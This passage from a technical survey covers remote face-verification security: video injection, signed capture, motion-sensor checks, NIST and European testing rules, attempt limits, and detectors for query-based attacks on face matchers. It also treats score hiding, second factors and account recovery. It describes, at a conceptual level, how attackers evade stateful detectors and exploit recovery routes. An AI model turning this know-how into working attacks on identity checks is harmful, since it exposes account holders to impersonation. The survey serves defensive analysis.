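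Attestation describes the phone and the app but not the video, which can be protected by *signed capture*. Software or hardware on the device computes a digital signature over the video, and the signature no longer verifies if anyone changes the video afterwards. This doesn't protect against changes made before signing. If the app signs frames it receives from the operating system, a compromised operating system can supply a deepfake and the app will give it a valid signature. An app's signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the attestation that comes with it.

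Signing images inside the camera module would remove the operating system from the chain of trust. But phones crop, brighten and compress images after the sensor records them, and each of these steps invalidates any signature made before it. The phone would have to do this processing in protected hardware too, or send the server the unprocessed frames.

Even a perfect chain of signatures proves only that a real camera recorded the scene, which may be a screen playing a deepfake. The signatures still help the defender, because they force the attacker to show the fake to the camera, where depth and glare can expose it.

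### Tying a recording to one session

A signed video stolen on Monday still has a valid signature on Tuesday, so the server needs evidence that the recording is fresh. The simplest method is to include a new random number from the server in each session's signed data, so that a signature from one session fails in the next. This requires no extra effort from the user, and it is as trustworthy as the signing key.

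Where there is no signature, the server can fall back on a random prompt, such as a turn of the head or a sequence of coloured flashes. If the server picks each of k flashes at random from n colours, an old recording has the right sequence with probability

p = 1 / nᵏ

With four colours and six flashes, the chance of guessing the sequence is 1 in 4,096. The formula applies only to an attacker who has to guess. Software on a compromised device can receive the challenge as soon as the legitimate app does and start preparing a response. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe attackers who enlarge a still picture on demand during the session, and others who swap the victim's face onto their own in real time, so they can turn their heads whenever the server asks.

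The server has to choose challenges that software cannot render convincingly before the deadline, based on an estimate of how long rendering takes. That estimate goes out of date as generators get faster, and the server can't shorten the deadline freely because honest customers on slow connections also need time. NIST requires staff on live video calls to give random cues of this sort, such as asking applicants to move an object between the camera and their face. Passing a hand or a card across the face is awkward for face-swapping software, which has to redraw whatever the object uncovers.

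### Movement that fits a selfie

Taking a handheld selfie produces a pattern in the phone's motion sensor readings. Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, recorded this pattern inside a commercial identity-checking app. People tilt the phone towards upright before the picture, hold it nearly still for about a second afterwards, and then tilt it back. A phone lying on a desk doesn't move this way, and an emulator has no physical motion to measure.

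Rantahalvari and colleagues collected 375 genuine selfies from 30 people, recorded at 50 readings per second. Each person was seated and took part in one session, and everyone used the same model of phone. The researchers trained detectors only on genuine recordings and set the threshold to reject about 1% of them. For the tests on genuine users, they used people whose recordings were not in the training data.

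They imitated three situations in which the picture and the movement might disagree, without injecting any video. In the first two, the phone's real camera filmed a face on another screen, with the phone either lying still or in someone's hand. For the third, they took genuine selfies and shifted the recorded capture time by 1.5 to 3 seconds, as might happen when software processes or replaces the video. The table gives results for two of the detectors, which both measure how far a recording is from the nearest genuine ones.

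| | Recordings | ROCKAD | QUANT with 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted: phone lying still | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Accepted: phone in hand, filming a screen | 11 | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Accepted: genuine movement, shifted in time | 18 | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Accepted: average of the three rows | | 43.8% | 32.0% |
| Genuine selfies rejected | | 0% | 2.4% |

The averages weight six recordings of a motionless phone as heavily as eighteen time-shifted ones. If each recording counts equally, the acceptance rates rise to about 55% and 46%. The perfect score in the first row is also weak evidence, because a detector that misses a third of such attacks on average would still catch all six about 9% of the time.

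The time-shifted recordings come closest to an injection attack, and the detectors accepted at least two-thirds of them. A real attacker could do better by holding a rooted phone normally, pointing it at their own face and injecting a different video in place of the camera's. The motion sensors would then record a genuine selfie, and the detector should accept the attack as often as it accepts honest users, which is 98% to 100% of the time. Rantahalvari and colleagues acknowledge that motion cannot expose this attack and exclude it from their study.

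Researchers have fed false motion data to Android apps without rooting the phone, though Android has since closed some of those routes. The service therefore has to trust both the sensors and the software that carries their readings.

A stricter check would compare the phone's movement with the video. When the phone tilts, the background should shift at the same moment and by a matching amount. An attacker would then need a fake whose background follows the phone's movement, or sensor readings computed from the fake. The study did not test this, because its data leaves out faces for privacy reasons.

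Motion checks remain attractive because the user doesn't have to do anything. The accelerometer alone did as well as three sensors together, so the checks could work on cheap phones. They would stop an attacker who runs many emulators, or many phones on a rack, without simulating movement. But the same recordings also helped identify who was holding the phone. Among these 30 people, one classifier told users apart with an equal error rate of 1.07%, although it accepted 7% of impostors at the threshold fixed in advance. NIST counts the angle at which someone holds a phone as a biometric and requires explicit consent before a service collects biometrics for identity proofing. A service that keeps motion recordings to recognise people would need that consent.

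### What the rules ask for

The identity proofing volume of NIST's guidelines requires services to use technical controls that raise confidence that the sensor is genuine, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken devices. Services must also examine all submitted media for signs of forgery and send data only over authenticated, encrypted channels. NIST only recommends device attestation and sensor authentication. Judging by the mechanisms, these priorities should be reversed, because the required checks are the ones a compromised phone can most easily defeat. NIST presumably did not want to exclude everyone who applies through a web browser, where a service usually cannot obtain attestation.

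The rule also sets no limit on the share of injection attacks that get through, although NIST requires that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks get through the whole system. A service could therefore meet the requirement with a virtual camera detector that misses one attack in ten. Services that use automated image analysis do have to document how often it misses the forgeries in their tests and show the figures on request to organisations that rely on the service. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists liveness checks among the defences against injected video, because the fake then has to pass them too, but NIST says this protection is incomplete.

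Europe has concentrated on testing. CEN's specification, CEN/TS 18099, is provisional and initially valid for three years from late 2024. Laboratories following it inject false samples and also test whether the product accepts legitimate users, because a detector that rejected everybody would otherwise score perfectly. CEN leaves physical fakes to the older standard, though a liveness detector may count as part of a product's defence against injection.

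The test laboratory iBeta explained the levels of testing in a sponsored post on Biometric Update. The specification gives each attack points for the time, expertise and access it requires, and a product has to withstand every attack up to a certain total. Attacks at the Substantial level include virtual webcams and emulators. At the High level, the laboratory alters the phone's operating system so that false video arrives through the normal camera route. As tools improve, an attack can lose points and move to an easier level.

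This scale separates the mechanisms well. A check that trusts the operating system may be enough for a product to pass at the Substantial level, but the High level tests products against an attacker who controls the operating system. A certificate covers the whole system, though. According to iBeta, a product passes if any part of it stops the attack, so a buyer who takes only the injection detector from a certified package cannot assume that it would pass on its own.

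iBeta's David Yambay, who is helping to write the international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, expects it to follow the European specification in many respects and to be more comprehensive, with many details still under discussion in mid-2026.

European law makes these tests compulsory for some companies. *Qualified trust service providers* are supervised companies that issue certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, among other things. Their rules for identity proofing come from a specification by ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, which has a Baseline and an Extended level. Extended proofing with a face check requires injection testing at CEN's High level, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. An act that the EU published in April 2026 applies the same specification to remote enrolment for the EU's new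 digital identity wallets.

Several dates apply, and they are easy to confuse:

- 21 May 2026 was the date by which the providers had to align with the revised EU law on electronic identity, eIDAS 2.0.
- The end of 2026 is the deadline under ETSI's rules for testing presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher accuracy, as Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports.
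- 19 August 2027 is the date from which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the ETSI specification the reference standard for issuing qualified certificates. The Commission also gives this as the latest date for a first laboratory test of certain checks on physical identity documents, with a repeat every second year.

A provider that misses the December date therefore does not meet ETSI's specification more than seven months before the Commission's regulation applies. ETSI is turning the specification into a full European standard, which was still a draft in July 2026 according to the vendor Innovatrics' page *ETSI TS 119 461*.

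### Honest users whose devices fail

A device can fail these checks without any attack. An old phone may lack the hardware for attestation. Some people replace their phone's operating system because the manufacturer has stopped updating it, and the phone may then fail attestation despite having fewer known flaws than before. Others use a computer with a virtual camera running because they blur their background at work or use their phone as a webcam. Iriun Webcam, which lets a phone serve as a webcam, appears by name in the attack sessions of Kurmankhojayev and colleagues.

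Their data suggests that a detector might wrongly suspect users of less common platforms. Attacks made up 225 of the 234 sessions from Linux computers and 264 of the 359 from Windows with Firefox, but about 4% of those from Android with Chrome. The model did not receive the platform as an input, but cameras respond differently under different systems and browsers, so it may partly have learned to recognise Linux. Genuine Linux users would then look suspicious because of their operating system rather than their camera, and there were only nine genuine Linux sessions for the model to learn from.

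NIST requires services to assess their biometric technology with the devices their users are likely to have, and to document how they handle errors and exceptions. It also recommends *trusted referees*, trained staff who can take over a case when an automated check fails. NIST lists older people, people with disabilities and people with limited access to computers among those who may need one.

The exception for users whose devices fail attestation has to be as hard to abuse as the normal route. Attackers with rooted phones will also fail attestation, and they will choose a video call if a tired employee is easier to fool than the server. NIST warns that injection threatens calls with staff too, which is the reason for the training and the random cues. Meeting in person avoids the problem because the service controls the camera or doesn't need one, but it costs more and many applicants live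 far from an office.

ETSI also allows European providers to verify an applicant through an existing electronic ID, which at the Extended level must meet the EU's highest assurance level. This helps people who already have such an ID and can use it on the device that just failed the check. Existing customers are easier to verify, because if a service can't trust the camera, it can ask for a login key on hardware they registered earlier.

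## Detecting attacks from the pattern of attempts

A service that can't tell whether one picture is genuine can still detect an attack from a series of them. A single failed face match means little, because customers often fail in bad light. Thirty failures with thirty different faces point to an attack, and so do two thousand pictures that differ by a few pixels, even if each picture looks genuine.

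### Limits on failed attempts

The simplest rule limits consecutive failures. NIST allows five failed biometric attempts in a row, or ten if the system has presentation attack detection that meets its requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures in a row (100 with presentation attack detection), it must disable the biometric and offer another factor if the user already has one. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* describes a stricter rule, which requires the passcode after five failed matches.

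A stranger's chance of at least one false match in Q independent tries has the same form as the chance of matching one of Q enrolled people in a one-to-many search:

P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^Q

With an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match in five tries is 1 − 0.9999⁵ = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. In thirty tries it is 0.0030, or about 1 in 334. At NIST's overall caps of 50 and 100 failures, it is 0.5% and 1%, respectively.

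The formula assumes attempts are independent. A stranger who shows the same face five times gets nearly the same score each time, so their chance of success is lower than the formula predicts. Someone who tries a different face each time does about as well as predicted. When Paik and Hwang tried 30 random faces per target at this FMR, the success rate on LFW was 0.33% against ElasticFace and 0.29% against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face comparison service. Faces built to match many people succeeded roughly three to five times as often, so a limit based on the FMR alone allows too many attempts by an attacker who prepares such faces.

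The FMR depends on the account. Apple puts the chance that a random person's finger unlocks a device at under 1 in 50,000, rising to as much as 1 in 10,000 if the owner has enrolled five fingers. For Face ID, it warns that false matches are more likely with twins, siblings who look like the user, and children under 13.

NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures once the user logs in successfully. This is sensible for honest users, but it means that a customer who logs in every day also clears an attacker's failures every day. An attacker could then make four failed tries a day without ever triggering a delay. Over a year that is 1,460 tries, which by the formula give about a 14% chance of a false match. This applies only where a face alone opens the account and the attacker keeps trying new faces. A second count of all failures over several months, which successful logins don't reset,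 would detect this attack.

Limits rarely lock out honest customers. If a matcher rejects 5% of genuine attempts and the failures are independent, a customer fails five times in a row about three times in ten million. Lockouts are more common than that in practice, because a dim room or a bandaged cheek spoils every attempt. An attacker can also lock a customer out by repeatedly failing in their name. To reduce this risk, NIST suggests a test for bots before each attempt, waiting times that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, and checks on the IP address, location, timing and browser behind the attempt. These checks are a form of anomaly detection, and they are more informative than a count of failures alone.

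### Recognising a step-by-step search

An attacker who sees a similarity score for each picture can change a picture slightly, check whether the score rises, keep the changes that help and repeat. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking High Confidence* that earlier attacks of this kind on face matchers took 4,000 to 300,000 queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting an attacker's search for a working fake, instead of the finished fake, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Each query in a search is close to the one before, so their detector compares a new picture with the same account's earlier ones and raises an alarm if the nearest ones are too close. *Blacklight* (2020) reduces each picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of all earlier queries. Attackers then learned to space their queries just far enough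 apart to avoid rejection.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, responded by looking at the steps between pictures. Write xᵢ for the i-th picture as a list of pixel values. The step is δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, and their measure, *delta similarity*, is the cosine of the angle between one step and the next:

DS = cos(δᵢ₋₁, δᵢ)

Suppose an attacker probes around one picture x by sending x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is random noise of length r. The steps between successive attempts are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, which don't depend on x. Since the random directions are almost at right angles, each step is about √2·r long and the inner product of the two steps is about −r². The cosine between them is therefore about −r²/(2r²) = −0.5. An attack that tests each change together with its opposite gives about −0.71. Pictures from honest users give values scattered over a wide range.

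The detector collects the last 256 values in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies its shape. Park and colleagues trained the network on six known attacks against image classifiers. It detected more than 99% of each attack's queries, even when the attacks targeted a different classifier on a different image dataset. Four of the six attacks use only the classifier's decision, so the method does not depend on the service revealing scores.

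The false alarms are more worrying for face recognition. The detector wrongly flagged none of a shuffled set of small everyday pictures and 0.03% of a larger, more varied set. But it wrongly flagged 18% of consecutive film frames that showed similar heads, compared with 25% for *Blacklight* and 26% for another older detector. A customer who retakes a selfie several times produces a similar sequence.

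The detector also needs more than 250 queries to fill its histogram, while a login that follows NIST's rules allows at most 100 failures in a row, so it is of little use at a login screen. It suits a recognition service that answers thousands of queries from each business customer and has no such cap.

Park and colleagues also tested their own detector against attackers who hide a search by mixing in unrelated pictures. Detection stayed at 100% up to 1.5 unrelated pictures per attack query, fell to about 80% at two, and was close to zero at ten. A screening step that sets aside pictures unlike any recent one brought detection back above 99%. The attack that spaces out its queries beat *Blacklight* in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on the variant, but beat theirs in at most 5%.

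The detector did much worse in a later test. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues used a standard search attack that was not among the six in the training data, and filled the histogram beforehand to give the detector its best chance. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range, the detector flagged 8.7% of the queries and the attack succeeded on 64% of the pictures. When the limit was 5%, the detector flagged 0.7% of the queries and the attack succeeded on nearly all the pictures. The network had learned the shapes of particular searches, much as a fake detector can learn the dot pattern of one printer.

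Detectors that compare the pictures themselves may generalise better, but they can flag honest pictures that look alike. Ali and colleagues found that one of them, AdvQDet, flagged 99.7% of the standard attack's queries. It also flagged harmless pictures of 30 km/h speed limit signs, 91% of them with the looser of two settings and 32% with the stricter one. Selfies also resemble each other, so a face service should expect similar false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) aims to reduce them by linking related queries into a graph and judging the whole graph, which provides more information than a single suspicious resemblance. Ali and colleagues defeated this detector too, in a third of cases with the standard attack and more often when they restarted the attack.

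### Attacks without a visible search

Kim and colleagues choose 100 pictures of faces before the attack begins and send all of them, instead of searching step by step. They treat each score as the distance between that picture and the target's template, and use the distances to estimate where the template lies. No picture depends on an earlier answer, and each looks like a different person, as in ordinary traffic. For more than 92% of the people in LFW, the 100 scores were enough to build a face that Rekognition matched at a score threshold of 99, although the researchers submitted files directly and faced no liveness check. They did not test a detector on their queries, but one that measures the closeness of successive pictures or the angle between steps would have little to detect.

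A plain attempt limit works better here, since 100 different strangers in a row all claim to be the same customer. But NIST's highest cap is 100 attempts, and the attack begins to succeed at the strictest threshold after about 50 queries, so a login that returned scores would need a much lower cap.

Attempt limits and most query histories also assume that each attacker uses one account. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that such detectors have to link queries to a particular person, through an account or an internet address, and assume little collaboration between people. Two of the detectors that Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) compare in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* keep a separate history for each account. An attacker who splits a search among many accounts leaves only a fragment of it in each history. *Blacklight* avoids this problem by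 keeping one history for everybody, but an honest customer's queries may then be flagged because they happen to resemble someone else's.

Searching a shared history for every new picture is a bigger obstacle than storing it. For AdvQDet, Ali and colleagues report an estimate of about 95 gigabytes for 100 queries from each of a million users. Operators also clear the history from time to time. One detector does so every 24 hours, so an attacker can wait and begin again.

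Per-account limits on login attempts leave a simpler version of the same gap. Someone who tries one false face once at each of many accounts reaches no account's limit, and the expected number of false matches grows with the number of accounts. The server could detect the same face being used for many accounts by comparing each failed attempt with other recent failures. That would require keeping templates from failed logins, and NIST requires services to promptly erase login samples and the data derived from them. A service under those rules has to look for other links between attempts, such as a shared device or address, or a sudden rise in failures across all accounts. If an attacker uses a new face and a new device each time, only the rise in failures remains, and if the attempts are spread over months, even that may be too small to distinguish from ordinary mistakes.

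Attack activity is hardest for a service to detect when it happens outside the service's own systems. Many services buy their face matching from a provider such as Amazon and say so publicly. Paik and Hwang bought access to Amazon's Rekognition themselves and spent about $100 on comparing faces from public datasets with one another. They used the scores to work out which faces would match unusually many people. A bank using Rekognition would have seen only the final five, ten or thirty login attempts. The bank could stop naming its provider, but privacy rules often require companies to disclose how they handle face data and sometimes who else is involved. The provider does see the queries, but a customer who enrols 93,000 faces and compares them looks much like any other business with a large database.

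### Hiding or blurring the score

Kim and colleagues' attack needs scores from comparisons with the target's own template, so the obvious defence is to return only "accept" or "reject". This removes most of what the attacker learns. At the usual FMR, the system rejects 9,999 of every 10,000 strangers' faces, so a rejection rules out very little, whereas a score shows how close the face is to the target's.

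Some searches use only the system's decision, but they generally start with an input that the system already accepts and then refine it. An attacker who has such an input has already succeeded at impersonation. These searches also take many queries. One that Park and colleagues tested needed 2,221 on average against a classifier of tiny images, and an attempt limit would stop it long before that. Hiding scores and limiting attempts therefore work much better together than separately.

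Hiding the score barely affects a customer who is logging in. An app can still report that the picture was too dark, which reveals nothing about the template. The provider's business customers would lose more. Amazon's Rekognition returns a score from 0 to 100 and lets them choose the threshold. The default is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement. If the provider returned only a decision, a bank could not require a higher score for a large transfer, weigh a borderline match against other evidence, or notice that scores were drifting after a change of camera. The provider could offer several fixed thresholds, but answers at many thresholds would reveal the approximate score.

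So the score usually still exists on the server that applies the threshold. As Kim and colleagues note, insiders who can read the raw responses, such as developers at the service or its provider, can still use them. Hackers who break into that server, or into logs that record its scores, can too. If the provider applied the threshold and kept scores out of the logs, fewer people could read them, but some still could. Hiding the score at login also doesn't stop an attacker who buys a copy of the system, because the copy includes the score.

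For that case, Paik and Hwang suggest that providers add random noise to their scores, but they did not test this. Their evidence is indirect. They had to estimate the similarity behind Rekognition's score, and they attribute the attack's smaller gains on Rekognition than on open models to errors in that estimate.

Noise that changes with every response is weak protection, since averaging m answers to the same question cuts it by a factor of √m. Paik and Hwang spent most of their $100 on enrolling the faces, and the comparisons cost about $5. Repeating each comparison 100 times would have reduced the noise to a tenth and raised the total to less than $600. The provider should therefore give the same pair of pictures the same noise every time, though an attacker could still average over slightly altered pictures.

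Noise also harms honest customers who set their own thresholds. On ElasticFace, the thresholds for FMRs of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are 0.05 apart. A stranger who scores 0.19 fails the stricter threshold, but would pass whenever the noise added more than about 0.04. To restore the old FMR, the customer would have to raise the threshold, which would turn away more genuine users. A provider can avoid this by using the exact score for the decision and adding noise only to the score it reports, but the reported score is then unreliable for any other use.

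Another defense changes the matcher instead of the response. The attack with 100 pictures chosen in advance relies on the attacker's own model arranging faces much as the target model does, which holds for many public models. Kim and colleagues tried the method on two models trained in ways that alter this arrangement. At an FMR of 1 in a million, it succeeded 41% of the time on one and 0.13% on the other, against 85% to 89% on similar ordinary models. This defense would help even against an insider who sees every score. But Kim and colleagues kept the attacker's model the same throughout and did not test an attacker who trains a new one to imitate the altered arrangement.

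## What a second authentication factor adds

Every defence described so far tries to stop the service from accepting a false face. A second authentication factor limits the damage when the service accepts one anyway.

An *authentication factor* is a kind of proof of identity: something you know (such as a password or PIN), something you have (such as a phone or a plug-in security key), or something you are (such as a face or fingerprint). *Multi-factor authentication* (MFA) requires proofs of at least two different kinds. A password and a security question are both something you know, so together they count as one factor, and a trick that gets a person to type one will usually get them to type the other. NIST lets services use signs of fraud, such as an odd location or a burst of failed attempts, to add checks, but never in place of a factor.

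The case for a second factor rests on four premises:

1. A false face or voice gives the attacker only "something you are".
2. The login also requires a proof of another kind.
3. The attacker has to obtain that other proof separately, because nothing that helps in making the fake supplies it.
4. No other way into the account asks for less than the login does.

If all four premises hold, a fake biometric alone won't get an attacker in. A service can ensure the first two by choosing what its login screen asks for. Whether the attacker has to obtain the other proof separately depends on how the service delivers and checks it. People rarely state the premise that the attacker has no other way in, and it may be the most likely to fail.

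### NIST's rules for a biometric login

NIST's login guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 of July 2025, define three assurance levels. Level 1 accepts a single factor, and levels 2 and 3 require two distinct factors. A biometric counts only alongside a physical authenticator, so a face match alone does not qualify even at level 1. At level 2 the physical authenticator can be a printed list of one-time codes, a phone that receives codes, a code generator or a device that holds a cryptographic key. At level 3 it must be a device whose key cannot leave the hardware.

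| Subject | Rule for biometrics at login | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Only together with a physical authenticator, with a fresh comparison at each login | Required |
| Alternative | A non-biometric option for every user | Required |
| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, at one fixed threshold | Required |
| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Recommended |
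| Presentation attack detection (PAD) | For faces | Required |
| | For fingerprints and irises | Recommended |
| Attacks accepted by the whole system (IAPAR) | Below 7% in tests | Recommended |
| Voice comparison | Not allowed | Required |
| Failures in a row, no PAD | 5, then a wait of at least 30 seconds before each try, up to 50 | Required |
| Failures in a row, PAD that meets the rules | 10, then the same wait, up to 100 | Required |

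According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, this revision tightened the FMR rule from 1 in 1,000, partly because matchers had improved.

A system that only just met both limits would accept a stranger's own face once in 10,000 tries and a test laboratory's fakes up to 7% of the time, or 700 times as often. NIST requires face logins to have presentation attack detection but only recommends that they meet the 7% limit, which is binding for identity proofing. Tolerating that many fakes and leaving the limit as a recommendation both make sense if the physical authenticator provides most of the security, but they would be hard to defend for a login by face alone.

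### A face that unlocks a passkey

A *passkey* is a login key that a device holds for one website or app and releases after a local check. The exchange works like this:

1. At registration, the phone creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the service the public one.
2. At login, the service sends the phone a fresh random number.
3. The phone asks the user for a face, a fingerprint or a PIN and checks it locally.
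4. If the check succeeds, the phone signs the number with the private key, and the service verifies the signature with the public key.

NIST counts a login that relies on a face check on the customer's phone as two factors, the phone and the face. The second factor works well against a remote attacker. The service stores no face templates to steal, and even a perfect fake of the customer is useless to someone in another country, because it has to be shown to the camera on the customer's phone.

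A thief who holds the phone already has one factor and only has to get past the face check. In the Which? tests, a printed photo of the owner fooled 64% of the phones. If one of those phones also uses the face check to release passkeys, the thief needs only the phone and a picture of its owner. A relative or colleague who takes the phone probably has a picture.

A thief can also get in with the PIN instead of a fake face, either by watching the owner type it or by guessing it. NIST requires PINs of at least four characters, recommends six, and allows at most ten wrong entries in a row. Ten guesses succeed 0.1% of the time against a random four-digit PIN and 0.001% of the time against a random six-digit one. People don't pick PINs at random, so guessing works more often than that in practice. Even so, a thief with a fake that passes 7% of the time has a better chance by trying the face first.

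Malicious software on the phone might also try to use the key while the owner is looking at the screen for some other reason. NIST therefore doesn't treat a picture from the front camera as proof that the user meant to log in. When a service needs such proof, as at level 3, the user must also take an explicit action, such as tapping a button.

Passkeys resist phishing because the phone selects the key by the website's verified domain name. A copy of the bank's site at another address has no matching key, so the customer cannot give it a usable signature by mistake. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two attacks to test this resistance. In one, a corrupted authenticator generated keys that the attacker already knew. In the other, they changed the list of certificate authorities that the victim's browser trusts, so that a false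 site passed as the real one and could relay the real site's random number for the victim to sign. Both attacks worked without a fake biometric, but they required control over the victim's authenticator or browser beforehand. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds.

Many passkeys are *synced*, meaning that a provider copies the private key to the user's other devices. This makes losing a phone much less disruptive, but anyone who can add a device to the user's account with the provider may also receive the key. "Something you have" is therefore no longer one particular object, and the strength of the passkey depends partly on what the provider requires before adding a device. NIST accepts synced keys at level 2 and forbids them at level 3.

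Nobody has said publicly whether the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect passkeys. The companies' joint statement names no algorithms (Anthropic, 2026), but *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) relays a second-hand report that the weaknesses affect P-256, an elliptic curve that many passkeys use.

### A face compared on a server, plus a separate key

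A bank might compare faces on its own server and also require a plug-in security key. This brings back the risks of central comparison. But even a perfect fake does not give an attacker access without a signature from the key, and nobody can compute that signature from a face, a template or a recording.

The face check also protects against misuse of a lost key, though less well than the key protects against a faked face. Someone who finds the key still has to fake the owner's face, which isn't very hard if the key is attached to a staff pass with a photograph.

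The two factors may no longer be separate if the key is stored on the phone that takes the selfie. Malicious software with enough control of that phone could inject a false video and request the signature, so one break-in would supply both factors. Device attestation may reveal a compromised phone, within the limits described earlier. A separate key with a button is a simpler safeguard because it signs only after the customer presses the button.

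### A face plus a texted code

A code sent by text message is meant to prove that the customer has the registered phone, but an attacker can get the code without the phone. The attacker can persuade the phone company to move the customer's number to another SIM card, or ask the customer for the code under some pretext.

Guessing is the smallest threat to a second factor. NIST limits consecutive failed attempts to 100 for authenticators in general, and 100 guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

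The main weakness of a hand-typed code is that nothing ties it to the session in which the customer meant to use it, so a fake website can pass it straight to the real one. If the fake website also asks for a short selfie video "to confirm your identity", one visit gives the attacker both the second factor and the material for a fake face, even though a face and a phone are different kinds of proof. If the second factor were a passkey, the website could still collect the video but not a usable signature. NIST therefore does not count any hand-typed code as phishing-resistant, including codes from an app, and requires services at level 2 to offer a phishing-resistant option.

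Codes sent by text or voice call are also vulnerable through the telephone network, and they are the only authenticators that NIST currently classes as *restricted*. A service that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, explain the risk to its users, include it in its own risk assessment and plan for NIST to stop accepting them. NIST did not ban them because some public services still need them.

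### A face and a voice from the same video call

If a service asks for both a face and a spoken phrase, an attacker has to pass two matchers and two detectors, which is more work than passing one of each. A stranger who doesn't try to imitate the customer will rarely match both. But a recording of one video call contains the customer's face and voice, and a learned model can imitate both from it, so the attacker doesn't have to steal anything else to pass the second factor.

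Two biometrics therefore count as one factor. NIST would reject this pair anyway, since it requires two distinct factors and forbids voice comparison at login. The benefit of combining several biometrics is lower error rates.

An attacker normally can't get a fingerprint from a video call, so a face and a fingerprint may be harder to collect together than a face and a texted code. If NIST's rule is meant to make attackers commit two separate thefts, counting kinds of proof is only a rough guide to whether they have to. The rule still makes sense because a customer can't replace a leaked face or fingerprint, whereas a stolen phone or key can be cancelled within minutes of the owner's call.

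### A face scan that registers a new phone

The most damaging case is a face scan that replaces the second factor. For example, a bank might require a passkey at every login but let customers who have lost their phones register a new one by scanning their face. An attacker with a good fake can then skip the login page and claim to have lost the phone. If the fake passes the scan, the bank registers the attacker's phone.

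The attacker needs the fake only once, to register a new phone. That phone's local check compares against whatever face its holder has enrolled, so the attacker can then use their own face, and the bank receives a valid signature from a registered device at every later login. Although the login page requires two factors, only one protects the account in practice, because an attacker can choose the easiest way in.

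NIST requires a customer who can still log in and wants to add a phone to authenticate at the highest level the account supports, or the highest level at which the new phone will be used, whichever is lower. If the account has two factors and the new phone is meant for two-factor login, a face scan alone is not enough. The service must also notify the customer through a channel independent of the session in which the phone was added.

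*Recovery* is for customers who have lost the authenticators they need, so NIST has to accept something else. Of the level 2 routes described earlier, those that use recovery codes don't involve a face. Repeated identity proofing can come down to a single face comparison, and then an attacker whose fake passes that comparison has no other factor to defeat.

Moving customers up to level 3 does not close this route. If a level 3 account went through identity proofing at either of the two lower proofing levels, NIST allows the same recovery methods as at level 2. An attacker may therefore be able to replace a customer's hardware key through a remote face check, even if the key cannot be copied. Recovery is stricter only for accounts proofed at the highest level, where it requires a match with a biometric that the service collected in an attended session on its own premises.

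The case for face-based recovery is that people lose phones and the alternatives are not obviously better. An email link is only as safe as the mailbox, and a cloned voice can fool a help desk. A face scan with good detection could well stop more impostors than either. For more protection, a service can require both the scan and a code the customer printed at enrolment. NIST requires the code to contain at least 64 random bits, and a recording of the customer's face would not reveal it.

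A bank could also wait a few days before letting the new phone make payments, and meanwhile alert the owner at every address on file. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses and to tell the owner how to dispute the change. It mentions that recovery may involve long waits, but sets no minimum. Better still, the customer can register two keys at the start, so that losing one doesn't require recovery. NIST requires services to allow this and recommends that they encourage it.

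Weak account recovery is common, at least through email. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) reports a review of the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer multi-factor login and a test of 71 of them with real accounts. At many sites, the researchers could bypass or disable the second factor with only access to the account's email address. They did not test face scans, but a face scan that can reset all the other credentials would create the same weakness.

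Attackers have easier routes besides recovery. Okta's *Why basic MFA isn't enough to defeat modern phishing* describes attacks in which criminals make a login fall back from a phishing-resistant method to a weaker one and then intercept the weaker one. Okta, which sells login services, says it has seen these attacks in use. A customer with a passkey is exposed to them as long as the account also accepts a texted code.

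An open session can be another such route. NIST recommends that a level 2 session close after an hour without activity. Until the overall time limit runs out (NIST recommends at most 24 hours), the service may let the user back in with only a password or a biometric match, because the session secret on the device stands in for the physical authenticator. Someone who picks up a laptop in that period may need only a fake biometric. At level 3, the user has to complete the full login again.

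### Why identity proofing has no earlier factor to lean on

During identity proofing, the service has no prior relationship with the applicant, so the closest equivalent to "something you have" is the identity document. But if the service can view the document only through the applicant's camera, it cannot easily distinguish a physical card from a good picture of one.

A fake document can make a fake face unnecessary. If the attacker puts their own portrait on a forged card in the victim's name, the selfie shows a live person, comes from a genuine camera and matches the card. Liveness and injection detection therefore don't flag the selfie. They address attacks that pair a genuine document with a fake video of its owner.

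Evidence that works like a second factor has to come from a source the applicant doesn't control. A passport chip carries data signed by the government that issued it, so an attacker who forges the printed page cannot forge the chip's contents. A letter to an address that official records already link to the person is useful for a similar reason, as is an existing electronic ID. A code sent to a phone number the applicant has just entered shows only that the applicant can receive messages at that number.

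An error at this stage also compromises later logins. If an impostor gets through, the service registers the impostor's phone, and the impostor can then log in with two factors. Multi-factor login then protects the impostor's access and locks out the person whose name is on the account.

### What field studies have measured

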